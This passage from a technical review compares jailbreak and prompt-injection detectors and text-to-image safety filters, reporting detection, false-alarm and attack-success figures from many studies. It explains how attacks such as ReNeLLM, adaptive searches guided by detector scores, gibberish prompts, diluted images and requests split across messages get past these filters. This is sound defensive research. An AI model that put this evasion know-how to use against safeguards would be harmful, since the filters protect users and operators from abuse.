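| Word counts, best classifier by detection rate | 96% | 0.986 |
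| Fine-tuned BERT | 98% | 0.997 |

Fine-tuning made a large difference, but counting words worked almost as well, so the jailbreaks must share a distinctive vocabulary. Many mention ChatGPT, OpenAI, ethics or "DAN," a well-known role that users ask chatbots to play. A detector can score highly on these prompts by recognizing how people on certain forums write, without identifying what the prompts request.

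### Attack types and sources absent from training

Hawkins and colleagues tested whether their detector, a fine-tuned BERT model, would recognize new tactics. They removed one type of jailbreak at a time from the training data, then tested the model on that type. It caught 96% of prompts that asked the chatbot to play a character and 92% of those that made an ethical argument for breaking the rules. It caught 96% to 100% of the other three types, but those types resemble each other, so the training data still contained similar examples.

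These results are encouraging but probably too high. About 95% of the jailbreaks came from a single collection, which also supplied most of Galinkin and Sablotny's. Leaving one type of jailbreak out of the training data removes its tactic but not the vocabulary it shares with the other types. Hawkins and colleagues also used a classifier to sort most of the jailbreaks into types, so some prompts of the type they meant to exclude may have stayed in the training data under another label.

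In a harder test, Fomin trained a classifier on all but one of 17 collections of prompts, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each collection, covering 105,000 prompts in all. The classifier used the embedding that Llama 3.1 8B computes in its final layer at the end of a prompt. Its AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary random splits but 0.912 on collections it hadn't seen. With three other models, from Google and Alibaba, it fell by 8 to 16.5 points.

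Despite an AUROC of 0.912, the classifier's performance varied widely between collections. At the default threshold, it caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench, although both are lists of plainly worded harmful requests. It flagged 0.4% of one set of everyday instructions and 17% of a set of office emails. For one collection of planted instructions, it caught 99% when it used embeddings from Llama and none when it used those from the smallest of the other models.

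Fomin found that a second classifier using the same embeddings could identify which collection a prompt came from 89% of the time. Six of the collections contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts, so a detector could classify those prompts correctly just by recognizing their source. This can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on collections that contain both attacks and harmless prompts. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, closed almost none of the gap.

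A distance-based version of the filter measured how far a prompt lay from the typical attack and the typical harmless prompt. Its accuracy on unseen collections was 5.8 points lower than the trained classifier's, and the difference was largest for planted instructions. A distance check is easy to update, but it seems to need stored examples that closely resemble the next attack.

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, also ran existing filters on the same prompts. In the table, "prompted model" means Llama 3.1 8B instructed to act as a judge. Fomin's classifier uses a strict threshold and was not trained on the collection being tested.

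| Prompts flagged | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Prompted model | Fomin's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 37% | 97% | 86% | 65% |
| Jailbreaks | 49% | 29% | 60% | 60% |
| Planted instructions | 37% | 27% | 7% | 53% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100% | 15% | 32% | 69% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard caught nearly every plain harmful request but fewer than a third of the jailbreaks. Part of that difference may come from how attacks are defined. Some collections count a prompt as an attack if it tries to talk a model out of its rules, even if it asks for nothing dangerous, but such a prompt fits none of Llama Guard's hazard categories. Prompt Guard 2 has the opposite strengths because Meta trained it to recognize attempts to manipulate a model. A company that installed only one of these filters would therefore miss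 many jailbreaks or many plain harmful requests.

Two other small detectors did worse. Protect AI's flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught none of the harmful requests and only 8% of the planted instructions. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82% of harmless prompts, which makes it useless as a filter. Detectors like these may react to words that often occur in attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a test set of harmless prompts that contain such words, made to expose this problem.

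### The same attacks against four input filters

Comparing filters across papers is difficult because the attacks, models and scoring all differ. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, kept these the same. They used 100 harmful requests, gave each attack the same number of tries against every filter, and had one model judge all the answers. After trying 19 attacks on undefended models, they chose five to represent the rest:

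- DSN, short for "Don't Say No," adds an optimized suffix to the request.
- "Adaptive" combines a hand-written template with an optimized suffix. The name comes from an earlier paper, and nobody adapted the attack to these filters.
- Refusal suppression uses a template meant to keep the model from refusing.
- SequentialBreak hides the request among harmless ones.
- ReNeLLM has a language model rewrite the request and place it inside another task.

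The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna-7B for a single run, in which the attacker tries each version of an attack once.

| Attack | No filter | Perplexity | Prompt Guard 2 | WildGuard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSN | 79.3% | 0.7% | 36.3% | 2.0% | 14.7% |
| Adaptive | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Refusal suppression | 74.2% | 77.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| SequentialBreak | 51.7% | 51.7% | 24.8% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
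| ReNeLLM | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.0% | 25.0% | 23.0% |

The perplexity filter stopped DSN almost completely but did not lower the success rate of any other attack. A filter can't make an attack work better, so the increases of about four points must come from randomness in the models' answers. Other differences of about that size may also be random.

The Adaptive attack also contains an optimized suffix, but the filter measured perplexity over the whole prompt, and the template probably lowered the score. A windowed filter might have caught the attack, but Luo and Han had already dropped theirs because it was worse than the four filters in the table at keeping the models' ordinary answers useful.

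Perplexity can pick out some hand-written jailbreaks. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025), perplexity's AUROC on attacks against Vicuna-13B was 0.43 to 0.55 for three role-play templates but 0.92 to 0.97 for three other templates. Most of a template's text stays the same from one request to the next, so the result depends largely on whether that text is odd, and an attacker whose template scores too high can choose another.

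WildGuard, an open guard model with 7 billion parameters, cut the success rate of four of the attacks to 7% or less. The ReNeLLM attack still succeeded on a quarter of the requests in a single run, and on 60% when the attacker used all 80 tries. The much smaller Prompt Guard 2 did as well as WildGuard against the two attacks that use fixed, widely known templates, but it had no measurable effect on ReNeLLM, which writes new text each time. Meta's training data for Prompt Guard 2 may well have contained those templates or similar ones.

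Neither the perplexity filter nor Prompt Guard 2 reduced ReNeLLM's success rate alone, but together they lowered it to 43%. This is probably because ReNeLLM makes up to 20 tries per request in each run. If one filter blocks some tries, another try can still succeed, so the filter can appear to have no effect. Two filters that block different tries leave fewer that can succeed.

A perplexity filter also helped a little when Luo and Han added it to two filters that read meaning, Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard. It reduced the ReNeLLM attack's success rate from 16.5% of requests to 10%, but increased the damage to ordinary use.

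### What the filters cost ordinary users

Luo and Han measured this damage, called utility loss, by comparing a model's answers to everyday instructions with those of a reference model, before and after adding a filter. The share of comparisons the model won fell by 8.9% with the perplexity filter, 9.6% with WildGuard, 6.7% with gpt-oss-safeguard and only 0.8% with Prompt Guard 2. Adding the perplexity filter to the combination of Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard increased the loss from 9.6% to 12.1%.

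The reported false-alarm rates are only for combinations of filters and come from 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but aren't. With GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guarded model, Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard together rejected 1.2% of the prompts. Two larger combinations, which also checked the model's answers, rejected between 7.2% and 8%.

The 1.2% seems inconsistent with the utility scores. The same two filters lowered utility by 6.3% on GPT-5.4-mini and 10.1% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Input filters like these can lower the score only by blocking instructions, and a refusal nearly always loses to a real answer, so the filters seem to have blocked well over 1.2% of everyday instructions. The scores don't give an exact share, because the filters checked the same instructions for both models and the losses still differed. XSTest has only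 250 short questions, so the everyday instructions are probably a better guide to what users would notice.

### Checking prompts or checking answers

WildGuard can judge a prompt alone or together with the answer, so Luo and Han also tested it as an exchange classifier. The table shows how often each attack succeeded in a single run with WildGuard in each role.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B, prompt only | Vicuna-7B, exchange | GPT-3.5, prompt only | GPT-3.5, exchange |
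|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSN | 2.0% | 8.3% | 2.3% | 12.0% |
| Adaptive | 0% | 6.2% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Refusal suppression | 1.0% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| SequentialBreak | 6.8% | 15.5% | 15.1% | 30.3% |
| ReNeLLM | 25.0% | 13.3% | 37.3% | 12.3% |

Checking the prompt alone worked better than checking the whole exchange against four of the five attacks, even though the exchange contains more text. WildGuard classifies whether the request is harmful when given only the prompt, and whether the answer is harmful when given the exchange. A harmful request is easy to detect when it is still in plain words. The exception was ReNeLLM, which disguises the request. The answer must still be useful to the attacker, so more of the harm is visible there.

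Errors by the judge may account for some of the smaller differences. In a sample of answers from guarded models, its labels matched human labels 90% of the time. If the judge labeled a harmless answer a successful attack, an exchange classifier that correctly let the answer through would be counted as missing an attack. This error couldn't affect an input filter that blocked the prompt, because there would be no answer to label.

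A test of Llama Guard gave contrasting results. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) applied filters to the finished results of four automated attacks. The attacks succeeded 10% to 47% of the time when Llama Guard checked prompts and 10% to 28% of the time when it checked answers. A perplexity filter did not change the success rates.

Which kind of filter works better therefore depends on the guard and the attack, which is a reason to use both kinds. Luo and Han tested two filters of each kind on Vicuna-7B, this time counting a defense as having failed on a request if any attempt succeeded.

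| Attack | No filter | Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard on prompts | Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on exchanges | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSN | 93% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 100% | 0% | 4% | 3% |
| Refusal suppression | 94% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| SequentialBreak | 100% | 19% | 56% | 20% |
| ReNeLLM | 91% | 48% | 11% | 4% |

The prompt filters provided most of the protection against SequentialBreak, and the exchange classifiers provided most of it against ReNeLLM. Using both pairs added about half a second to the average answer and lowered utility by 7.8%, slightly more than either pair alone.

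The benefit held for newer models. Against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ReNeLLM succeeded on 92% of 200 requests without a filter, 57% with Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard checking prompts, and 6% with the four filters in the table. On GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 52%, 21.5% and 0%. Both models are small. In trial runs on the most advanced commercial models, the attacks almost never worked, so filters had little to stop.

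*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports that under jailbreaks, the embeddings of safe and unsafe answers moved closer together. A check that relies on the distance between answer embeddings would therefore be less able to tell safe answers from unsafe ones during an attack.

### Attackers who can see the detector's score

The attackers in these tests didn't try to find out what a particular filter would let through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 defenses against attackers who could. Four of the defenses are detectors: Protect AI's, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small fine-tuned models, and Google hasn't published how Model Armor works.

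The detectors were meant to stop prompt injections, which are instructions planted in what an AI agent reads. Nasr and colleagues tested them with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the planted instruction, for example by deleting a file. A language model wrote and revised the instruction over up to 800 tries. After each try, it received the detector's confidence score and its decision on whether to flag the text.

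The table gives the results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard attack from AgentDojo. The last column shows the share of users' tasks that the agents completed.

| Detector | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 72% |
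| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The search beat three of the detectors at least 90% of the time and PIGuard 71% of the time. Successful searches typically needed between 21 and 46 tries, compared with 13 when there was no detector. Agents running on GPT-5 Mini were harder to attack, with success rates of 49% to 81%, but even without a detector the search succeeded only 75% of the time on that model.

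PIGuard did better, but the agent completed barely half as many tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would remain resistant if someone adjusted it to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

These figures don't apply directly to jailbreak filters. A planted instruction can look like a routine office rule, and only the context shows that the user never wanted it. Someone who asks for instructions for a weapon has to convey that request somehow, which gives a guard model more to find. The study also didn't test any of the larger guard models that Luo and Han tested.

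Another limit is that the attackers could see the score, which a commercial service would normally hide. But anyone can download Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard 2 or PIGuard and read the scores in private, so this access is realistic when an attacker knows which of them a company uses.

Attackers also don't always need the score. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest in which people attacked similar agents without being told about any defenses. In one challenge, 24% of submissions succeeded against an agent that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash behind Prompt Guard 2.

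Nasr and colleagues still see a place for detectors as one limited part of a broader defense, because they are easy to install and can block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks." Their results for the fixed attack only partly support this. PIGuard stopped that attack completely and Protect AI's detector halved its success rate, but Prompt Guard 2 and Model Armor hardly changed it. The evidence is stronger for jailbreaks. In Luo and Han's tests, Prompt Guard 2 completely stopped two well-known templates and lowered utility by less than 1%.

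## Text-to-image models: tests of prompt checks and image checks

An image generator first turns the prompt into an embedding, which guides the picture's content. Several input filters check this embedding instead of the words. They catch most gibberish that hides a forbidden request, but do worse on ordinary sentences that only imply a forbidden picture.

### How a prompt steers a picture

Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, has two main parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding. A diffusion model then starts from random noise and uses the embedding at every step to remove some of the noise until a picture remains. Two prompts with nearly the same embedding therefore produce similar pictures, even if they share no words.

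Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match captions with pictures. Training brought the embedding of "a dog on a sofa" close to the embeddings of such pictures. The encoder also produces embeddings for strings that nobody would write as a caption, but training did little to control what those embeddings are. The encoder splits an invented word into fragments of real words and combines them. There are so many possible strings that some are likely to have embeddings close to that of a forbidden concept, and a program can search for them by measuring the distance.

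*Unified Prompt Attack Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (2025) recounts an early finding by Daras and colleagues that abnormal text could get past text filters, and mentions an invented phrase that worked as a name for bugs. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for such wording. In a harmless demonstration, the researchers added a filter after OpenAI's DALL·E 2 to block cats and dogs, then replaced the animals' names with invented words. DALL·E 2 still drew the animals, and the filter didn't block them. The researchers had no access to DALL·E 2's encoder, so they measured distances with a similar public one.

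They also point out that an attack on an image generator has to pass the filter and still produce a picture that resembles the forbidden one. A prompt that moves too far from the forbidden concept passes the filter, but the picture is useless to the attacker.

The gibberish in an image prompt can replace the forbidden words, so a text filter has less to detect than with an adversarial suffix, which usually follows a forbidden request in plain words.

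### Naturalness is a weaker signal for image prompts

Many people write image prompts as lists of tags and names, such as "lighthouse, stormy sea, oil painting, dramatic light, wide shot," followed by the name of a painter. These lists have little grammar to help a language model predict the next word, so an ordinary, harmless image prompt can have high perplexity.

Few researchers have tested perplexity filters on image prompts. In *Erased but Exploitable*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity and ran a public gibberish detector. They compared two kinds of attack with 200 prompts from I2P, a collection of human-written prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures.

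| Prompts | Flagged as gibberish | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 51% | 505 |
| Gibberish attack | 100% | 4,736 |
| Fluent attack, simpler version | 33% | 653 |
| Fluent attack, full version | 26% | 569 |

The detector flagged 51% of the human-written I2P prompts, but only about a quarter of those from the full fluent attack. Because the I2P prompts are not harmless, the 51% is not a false-alarm rate, but it suggests that the detector would also flag many harmless prompts in the same style. Perplexity might still work against the gibberish attack, whose prompts had a mean perplexity nine times that of the human-written ones. But the means don't show how much the scores overlap, so they don't give a detection rate at any threshold.

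In *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter at different thresholds on harmless DALL·E prompts and on their own attack, which spreads a forbidden request over several messages. At a threshold of 400, the filter flagged harmless prompts about as often as attacks, or more often. At 1,000, it flagged attacks somewhat more often than harmless prompts but missed over 80% of them. Both thresholds would have caught most of the adversarial suffixes that Alon and Kamfonas tested in 2023.

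This failure is unsurprising because the messages in this attack are pieces of ordinary sentences. A more useful test would compare gibberish attacks with a large collection of harmless tag lists and report false-alarm rates, ideally for windowed perplexity too. No one seems to have run that test yet. Attackers already prepare for such filters, though. *AutoPrompt* (2025) describes an attack on image generators whose search includes a fluency constraint and a list of banned words.

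### Word blocklists

The simplest way to check a prompt's meaning is to look for forbidden words. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) tested such a blocklist alongside more elaborate filters in *Latent Guard*. They had a language model write prompts around 723 harmful concepts, then rewrite each prompt without the harmful part. In one example, a man who gets murdered becomes a man who gets kissed. They also made two other versions of each harmful prompt, one with a synonym for the concept and one with optimized text that the encoder encodes similarly to the original.

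The table gives the share of prompts that each filter classified correctly for 145 concepts that Liu and colleagues kept out of training. Half the prompts were harmless, so guessing would score 50%.

| Filter | Concept named | Synonym | Optimized text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word blocklist | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Distance between CLIP embeddings | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| Distance between BERT embeddings | 73.9% | 59.4% | 51.2% |
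| Language model asked to judge | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

The harmless prompts are the same in all three columns, so any change in a filter's accuracy comes from the harmful half. The blocklist's accuracy fell by 41.3 points when synonyms replaced the listed words, so its detection rate fell by twice that, or 82.6 points. It therefore caught at most 17% of the synonym prompts. By the same arithmetic, its false-alarm rate was between about 4% and 21%. The blocklist searched for strings of letters, so it could find a listed word inside a harmless one, such as "kill" in "skill."

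Simple embedding-distance checks weren't much better than guessing on synonyms or optimized text. The result for optimized text is a little odd, because the attack was supposed to give each altered prompt the same embedding as the original. An exact match would have left the CLIP check's accuracy unchanged. Either the match was loose or the check used a different embedding from the one the attack targeted.

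The language model's detection rate was about 23 points higher for optimized text than for plain requests, perhaps because the strange text itself made the prompt seem suspicious. If so, a filter meant to judge meaning may also have benefited from unnatural wording.

### Latent Guard

Latent Guard is a small trained layer added to the generator's own text encoder. It works like a blocklist but compares embeddings instead of letters.

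The encoder processes the prompt and each listed concept. For each concept, Latent Guard gives more weight to the parts of the prompt that relate to it. For "murder," the word "murdered" should count for much more than "a man gets." Latent Guard then combines the weighted parts into one embedding and measures its cosine similarity to the concept's embedding. It blocks the prompt if the similarity is too high for any listed concept. A company can add a concept without retraining the filter.

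Training pulled each harmful prompt toward its concept and pushed the harmless rewrite away. Without the harmless rewrites, Latent Guard's AUROC on synonyms of concepts seen in training fell from 0.91 to 0.61. Latent Guard adds about a millisecond of computing per prompt for 578 concepts, compared with 0.38 seconds for the language model.

Liu and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates, but their accuracy figures imply that on synonyms, the detection rate was only about 65 percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate. If Latent Guard caught 85% of the harmful prompts, it would also have flagged 20% of the harmless ones. Everyday prompts should be easier to classify than these near misses, but the test didn't measure how much easier.

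Latent Guard did worse on prompts from other sources. Its AUROC was 0.87 on a collection called Unsafe Diffusion and 0.75 when I2P prompts were mixed with harmless photo captions. Randomly removing half the concepts on its list cut accuracy on Unsafe Diffusion from 79% to 60%, so the filter mainly detects closeness to listed concepts rather than harm in general.

The optimized text in these tests targeted the text encoder, not Latent Guard, so the tests included no adaptive attacker. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) argues that such filters are fragile because they compare a prompt with one concept at a time. An attacker only has to reword the prompt until its similarity to the concept falls just below the threshold, and the filter's decisions reveal where that threshold is. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how often attackers would succeed against Latent Guard.

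### GuardT2I

*GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses a modified language model to turn the prompt's embedding back into a readable sentence that could have produced it. The filter searches this sentence for 25 forbidden words, then measures how similar it is to the original prompt. It rejects the prompt if it finds a forbidden word or if the two texts differ too much.

Yang, Gao and colleagues trained a language model on 10 million ordinary captions, some of them unsafe, and didn't need any examples of attacks. The model repeated a harmless prompt about a white teddy bear in a birthday hat word for word. When the prompt was gibberish with a forbidden meaning, the model usually produced a sentence that made the meaning explicit.

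The GuardT2I paper tests its filter on six sets of attack prompts and compares it with five other filters. The table includes OpenAI's moderation tool, which had the lowest average false-alarm rate of those five.

| Attack prompts | How they were made | GuardT2I, AUROC | GuardT2I, false alarms at 95% detection | OpenAI's tool, false alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | Search | 0.999 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
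| SneakyPrompt | Search | 0.979 | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Search | 0.989 | 6.6% | 40.2% |
| P4D | Search | 0.984 | 41.7% | 25.4% |
| I2P, sexual | People | 0.931 | 25.5% | 35.5% |
| I2P, all topics | People | 0.926 | 35.0% | 59.1% |

The paper's text gives GuardT2I's average AUROC as 0.984, but the six scores average 0.968. The average false-alarm rate, 19%, matters more to a company and is far too high for a public service. The AUROC and false-alarm rate for P4D are also hard to reconcile. Unless many prompts had tied scores, a detector with a 42% false-alarm rate at 95% detection can't have an AUROC above about 0.979.

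GuardT2I did much better against optimized attacks, excluding P4D, than against prompts written by people. When Yang, Gao and colleagues allowed a 5% false alarm rate, the four optimized attacks succeeded 3% to 10% of the time, while the sexual I2P prompts succeeded 26% of the time.

The way the filter works probably explains this. On four of the test sets, the forbidden-word check alone had an average AUROC of 0.60, the similarity check alone 0.95, and the two together 0.96. Nearly all the detection therefore came from a mismatch between the prompt and its translation. GuardT2I is partly a check for unnatural text, but it uses the generator's encoder to decide what is unnatural. If a fluent prompt hints at a forbidden picture, its translation can be almost identical to the prompt, and then only the list of 25 words can stop it. This happened with a prompt for a fake news picture of a famous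 politician, which GuardT2I passed. It also sometimes flagged harmless prompts with rare technical terms that the language model couldn't reproduce.

### Adaptive attacks on GuardT2I

Yang, Gao and colleagues also gave attackers full knowledge of GuardT2I. They took the search method behind MMA-Diffusion and added a second goal of making the prompt resemble its translation. They ran it on 100 forbidden prompts and varied the weight of that goal.

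| Weight on fooling the filter | Passed the filter | Of those, produced a forbidden picture | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 36% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 26% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 51% | 26% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 26% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 19% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 13% | 9% |

The attack got worse at producing the picture as it got better at passing the filter, because a prompt has to be more explicit to match its translation. This result is better evidence than a test on fixed attacks, and the tradeoff is an advantage of checking the embedding that controls the picture.

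A determined attacker would probably do better, for three reasons. Doubling the length of the search, to about half an hour per prompt, raised the highest success rate from 16% to 24%, so the shorter search hadn't reached the limit. The researchers also counted a picture as forbidden only if Stable Diffusion's own image checker flagged it, so any forbidden picture that the checker missed counted as a failed attack. Most importantly, the attack still searched for optimized text, and GuardT2I was already weaker against the fluent, indirect prompts that an attacker could write instead.

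### Newer filters inside the text encoder

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *AEIOU* that Latent Guard and GuardT2I rely on the wrong representation. They compared the final CLIP embeddings of more than 35,000 prompts and found that the embeddings of harmless and harmful prompts overlap considerably. Adding one word to a prompt can turn a beach scene into a forbidden picture while leaving most of the embedding unchanged.

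CLIP's encoder has many attention heads, each of which extracts different information from the prompt before the encoder combines their results. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that some heads separated harmful prompts from harmless ones much more clearly than the final embedding did. One head separated violence and hate but not sexual content, and another separated sexual content and hate but not violence. Their filter finds the direction in each head that best marks harmful prompts, and scores a new prompt by how far it lies along those directions. They report over 95% accuracy on every dataset and good results against adaptive attacks. But if half the prompts in a test are harmless, a filter with 95% accuracy could still wrongly flag up to 10% of the harmless ones, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a company could use it.

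*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Alibaba, uses the final embedding again and gets good results. The encoders may explain the difference. The five recent image generators in this study mostly use language models with billions of parameters to encode prompts, while CLIP's text encoder has about 63 million. A larger encoder may separate harmful scenes from similar harmless ones much more clearly.

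The InGuard classifier averages the encoder's output over all tokens and grades the prompt for sexual content, gore and five protected cartoon characters. In a test on 10,000 prompts, including harmless but borderline ones, its false-alarm rate was 3.8% to 6.6%, depending on the generator, compared with 8.0% and 13.1% for two separate text classifiers. It was also slightly more accurate on all three topics, even though it adds less than a tenth as many parameters.

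InGuard's training and test prompts came from the same process, in which a vision-language model described real pictures. Fomin's classifiers for chatbot prompts, which also used a model's own embeddings, did worse on collections they weren't trained on. InGuard hasn't been tested on prompts from other collections or against an adaptive attacker, and the team lists adversarial rewording as future work.

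The same study shows how quickly attack prompts go out of date. With no filter, prompts from MMA-Diffusion, which researchers had optimized against early versions of Stable Diffusion, produced sexual pictures 1% to 26% of the time on the five newer generators. Ring-A-Bell prompts did so 45% to 60% of the time. The team's own prompts, which simply describe real pictures, succeeded 31% to 77% of the time and beat both optimized attacks on four of the five generators. A filter can therefore score well by blocking gibberish that is no longer very effective, even though the prompts that work best are plain descriptions.

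### Stable Diffusion's image checker

Stable Diffusion comes with a classifier that checks the finished image. CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, so the classifier can compare the image's embedding with stored text embeddings of 17 forbidden concepts. If the cosine similarity to any of them exceeds a threshold, the user gets a black image.

The concepts concern sexual content, so the checker isn't designed to stop violence. It also has a weakness much like that of a whole-prompt perplexity filter. A picture's embedding reflects everything in the picture, and other content can dilute the forbidden part. As a rough model, suppose a picture contains one forbidden element and k unrelated ones of equal weight, and that their embeddings have no direction in common. The similarity to the forbidden concept is then

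cos = 1 / √(k + 1)

which is 1 for the forbidden element alone, 0.71 with one unrelated element and 0.5 with three. Real embeddings aren't this tidy, but Rando and colleagues exploited the effect in 2022, when they worked out the 17 concepts and surrounded forbidden requests with unrelated content by hand. According to Yang, Hui and colleagues, those prompts got past the checker only 23.5% of the time.

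Automated attacks did much better. Yang, Gao and colleagues cite a success rate of more than 85% for MMA-Diffusion against the checker, compared with at most 24% for their adaptive attack on GuardT2I. The two figures come from different experiments, so they can be compared only roughly.

*PLA* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six attack methods against a word blocklist combined with each of three image checkers. The table gives attack success rates for sexual content on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with one image per prompt.

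| Attack | Built-in checker | Q16 | MHSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 25% | 19% | 17% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 36% | 34% | 20% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 61% | 58% | 55% |
| Strongest new attack | 71% | 66% | 69% |

Q16 and MHSC cover more kinds of harm than the built-in checker but were hardly better against the strongest attacks. These results call for caution because Lyu and colleagues say they also used the three checkers to measure success, but don't explain how a picture could pass a checker and still count as forbidden.

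Their results on two commercial services are easier to interpret because six people judged the pictures. With four pictures per prompt, the strongest attack on DALL·E 3 produced at least one forbidden picture for 45% of sexual prompts and 52% of violent ones. On Stability.ai, the figures were 62% and 70%. Each topic had only 20 prompts, and the services don't disclose which of their checks failed.

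### Newer ways to judge pictures

A large vision-language model can judge a picture without a fixed list of 17 concepts. Zhao and colleagues had three people label pictures as appropriate or inappropriate, then gave GPT-4o the same instructions. GPT-4o caught 93.7% of the inappropriate pictures and flagged none of the appropriate ones. The test was easy because the researchers had excluded every picture on which the three people disagreed. They used GPT-4o only to score their experiments and considered its 6.3% miss rate too high for a safety filter.

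Image checks also waste computing, because the generator has to finish a forbidden picture before the checker can reject it. In tests by Yang, Gao and colleagues, generating a picture took 17.8 seconds, while GuardT2I needed 0.06 seconds and could run while the generator was working. The *InGuard* team reduced the waste by checking an estimate of the picture halfway through. Many recent generators learn to move from noise x₀ to a finished picture x₁ along a straight line, so a partly finished picture at time t is

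x<sub>t</sub> = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

At each step the generator predicts the velocity v = x₁ − x₀. Putting this into the first equation gives

x₁ = x<sub>t</sub> + (1 − t)·v

so the generator's latest prediction also gives an estimate of the finished picture at almost no cost. A classifier that checked this estimate after 44% to 50% of the steps scored only 0.3 to 1.7 points lower on F1 than one that checked the finished picture. When it detects something forbidden, the generator can skip the remaining steps.

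The team then compared the complete InGuard system with one that used a text classifier and a separate image classifier. InGuard combined the embedding classifier, the halfway check and a method that edits the embeddings of moderately risky prompts instead of refusing them. Without protection, the five generators gave a safe result for 44% to 57% of all requests, many of which were deliberately risky. The separate classifiers raised this to between 97.0% and 98.8%, and InGuard to between 97.9% and 98.8%.

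The two systems were therefore about equally safe, but InGuard interfered with fewer harmless requests. The separate classifiers blocked 9% to 11% of requests for which both the prompt and the original picture were safe, while InGuard blocked or noticeably changed 3% to 5% of these requests. InGuard's classifier may explain part of the difference. However, the two systems also used different thresholds, and InGuard edits many prompts that the other system would block, so the comparison can't show how much each of these factors contributed.

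### Fluent and indirect prompts

For both Latent Guard and GuardT2I, the lowest AUROC came from a test with I2P prompts, which people wrote without explicit keywords. The labels may be part of the reason, because I2P prompts produced sexual pictures only 3% to 16% of the time on newer generators in the *InGuard* tests. If a prompt in an attack set usually produces a harmless picture, a filter that passes it hasn't necessarily made a mistake. This objection applies less to the 26% attack success rate against GuardT2I, because that figure comes from a comparison with methods that act on the generator itself. At that rate, fluent prompts still succeed much more often than optimized ones.

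Language models have made fluent attacks cheap. *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (2023) used one to describe forbidden pictures in harmless, logical terms, so that the prompts would pass checks on both meaning and naturalness. The rewritten prompts got past the filters of DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, and 28 of them cost a dollar. The result is now dated, and the designs of these commercial filters are secret, so the test doesn't show how well a trained embedding check would have done.

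An attacker can also spread a request over several messages. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a simulated image service they built, which stores earlier messages and combines them into one prompt. With OpenAI's moderation tools checking both the messages and the pictures, their attack succeeded on 32% of requests in one test set and 29% in another. The best earlier attack succeeded on 12% of the first set. The input filter checked each message before the service combined them, so it never checked the full request. A filter on the combined prompt could check the full request, but Zhao and colleagues report that their attack still worked against the targeted defenses they tried.

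Fluent and indirect prompts weaken embedding checks, but no one has tested Latent Guard, GuardT2I or InGuard against an adaptive attacker who writes fluent prompts. Such an attacker would probably succeed more often than the available numbers suggest.

### What carries over to language models

The good results on gibberish are the ones that carry over least to chatbots. An image generator can draw forbidden content only if the prompt's embedding represents it, so the embedding reveals the attack even when gibberish replaces the forbidden words. An adversarial suffix for a chatbot doesn't need to represent anything forbidden, because the request beside it already does. Translating the suffix back into plain language might reveal an attempt to prevent a refusal, but there is no reason to expect the translation to be close in meaning to a concept such as "poison."

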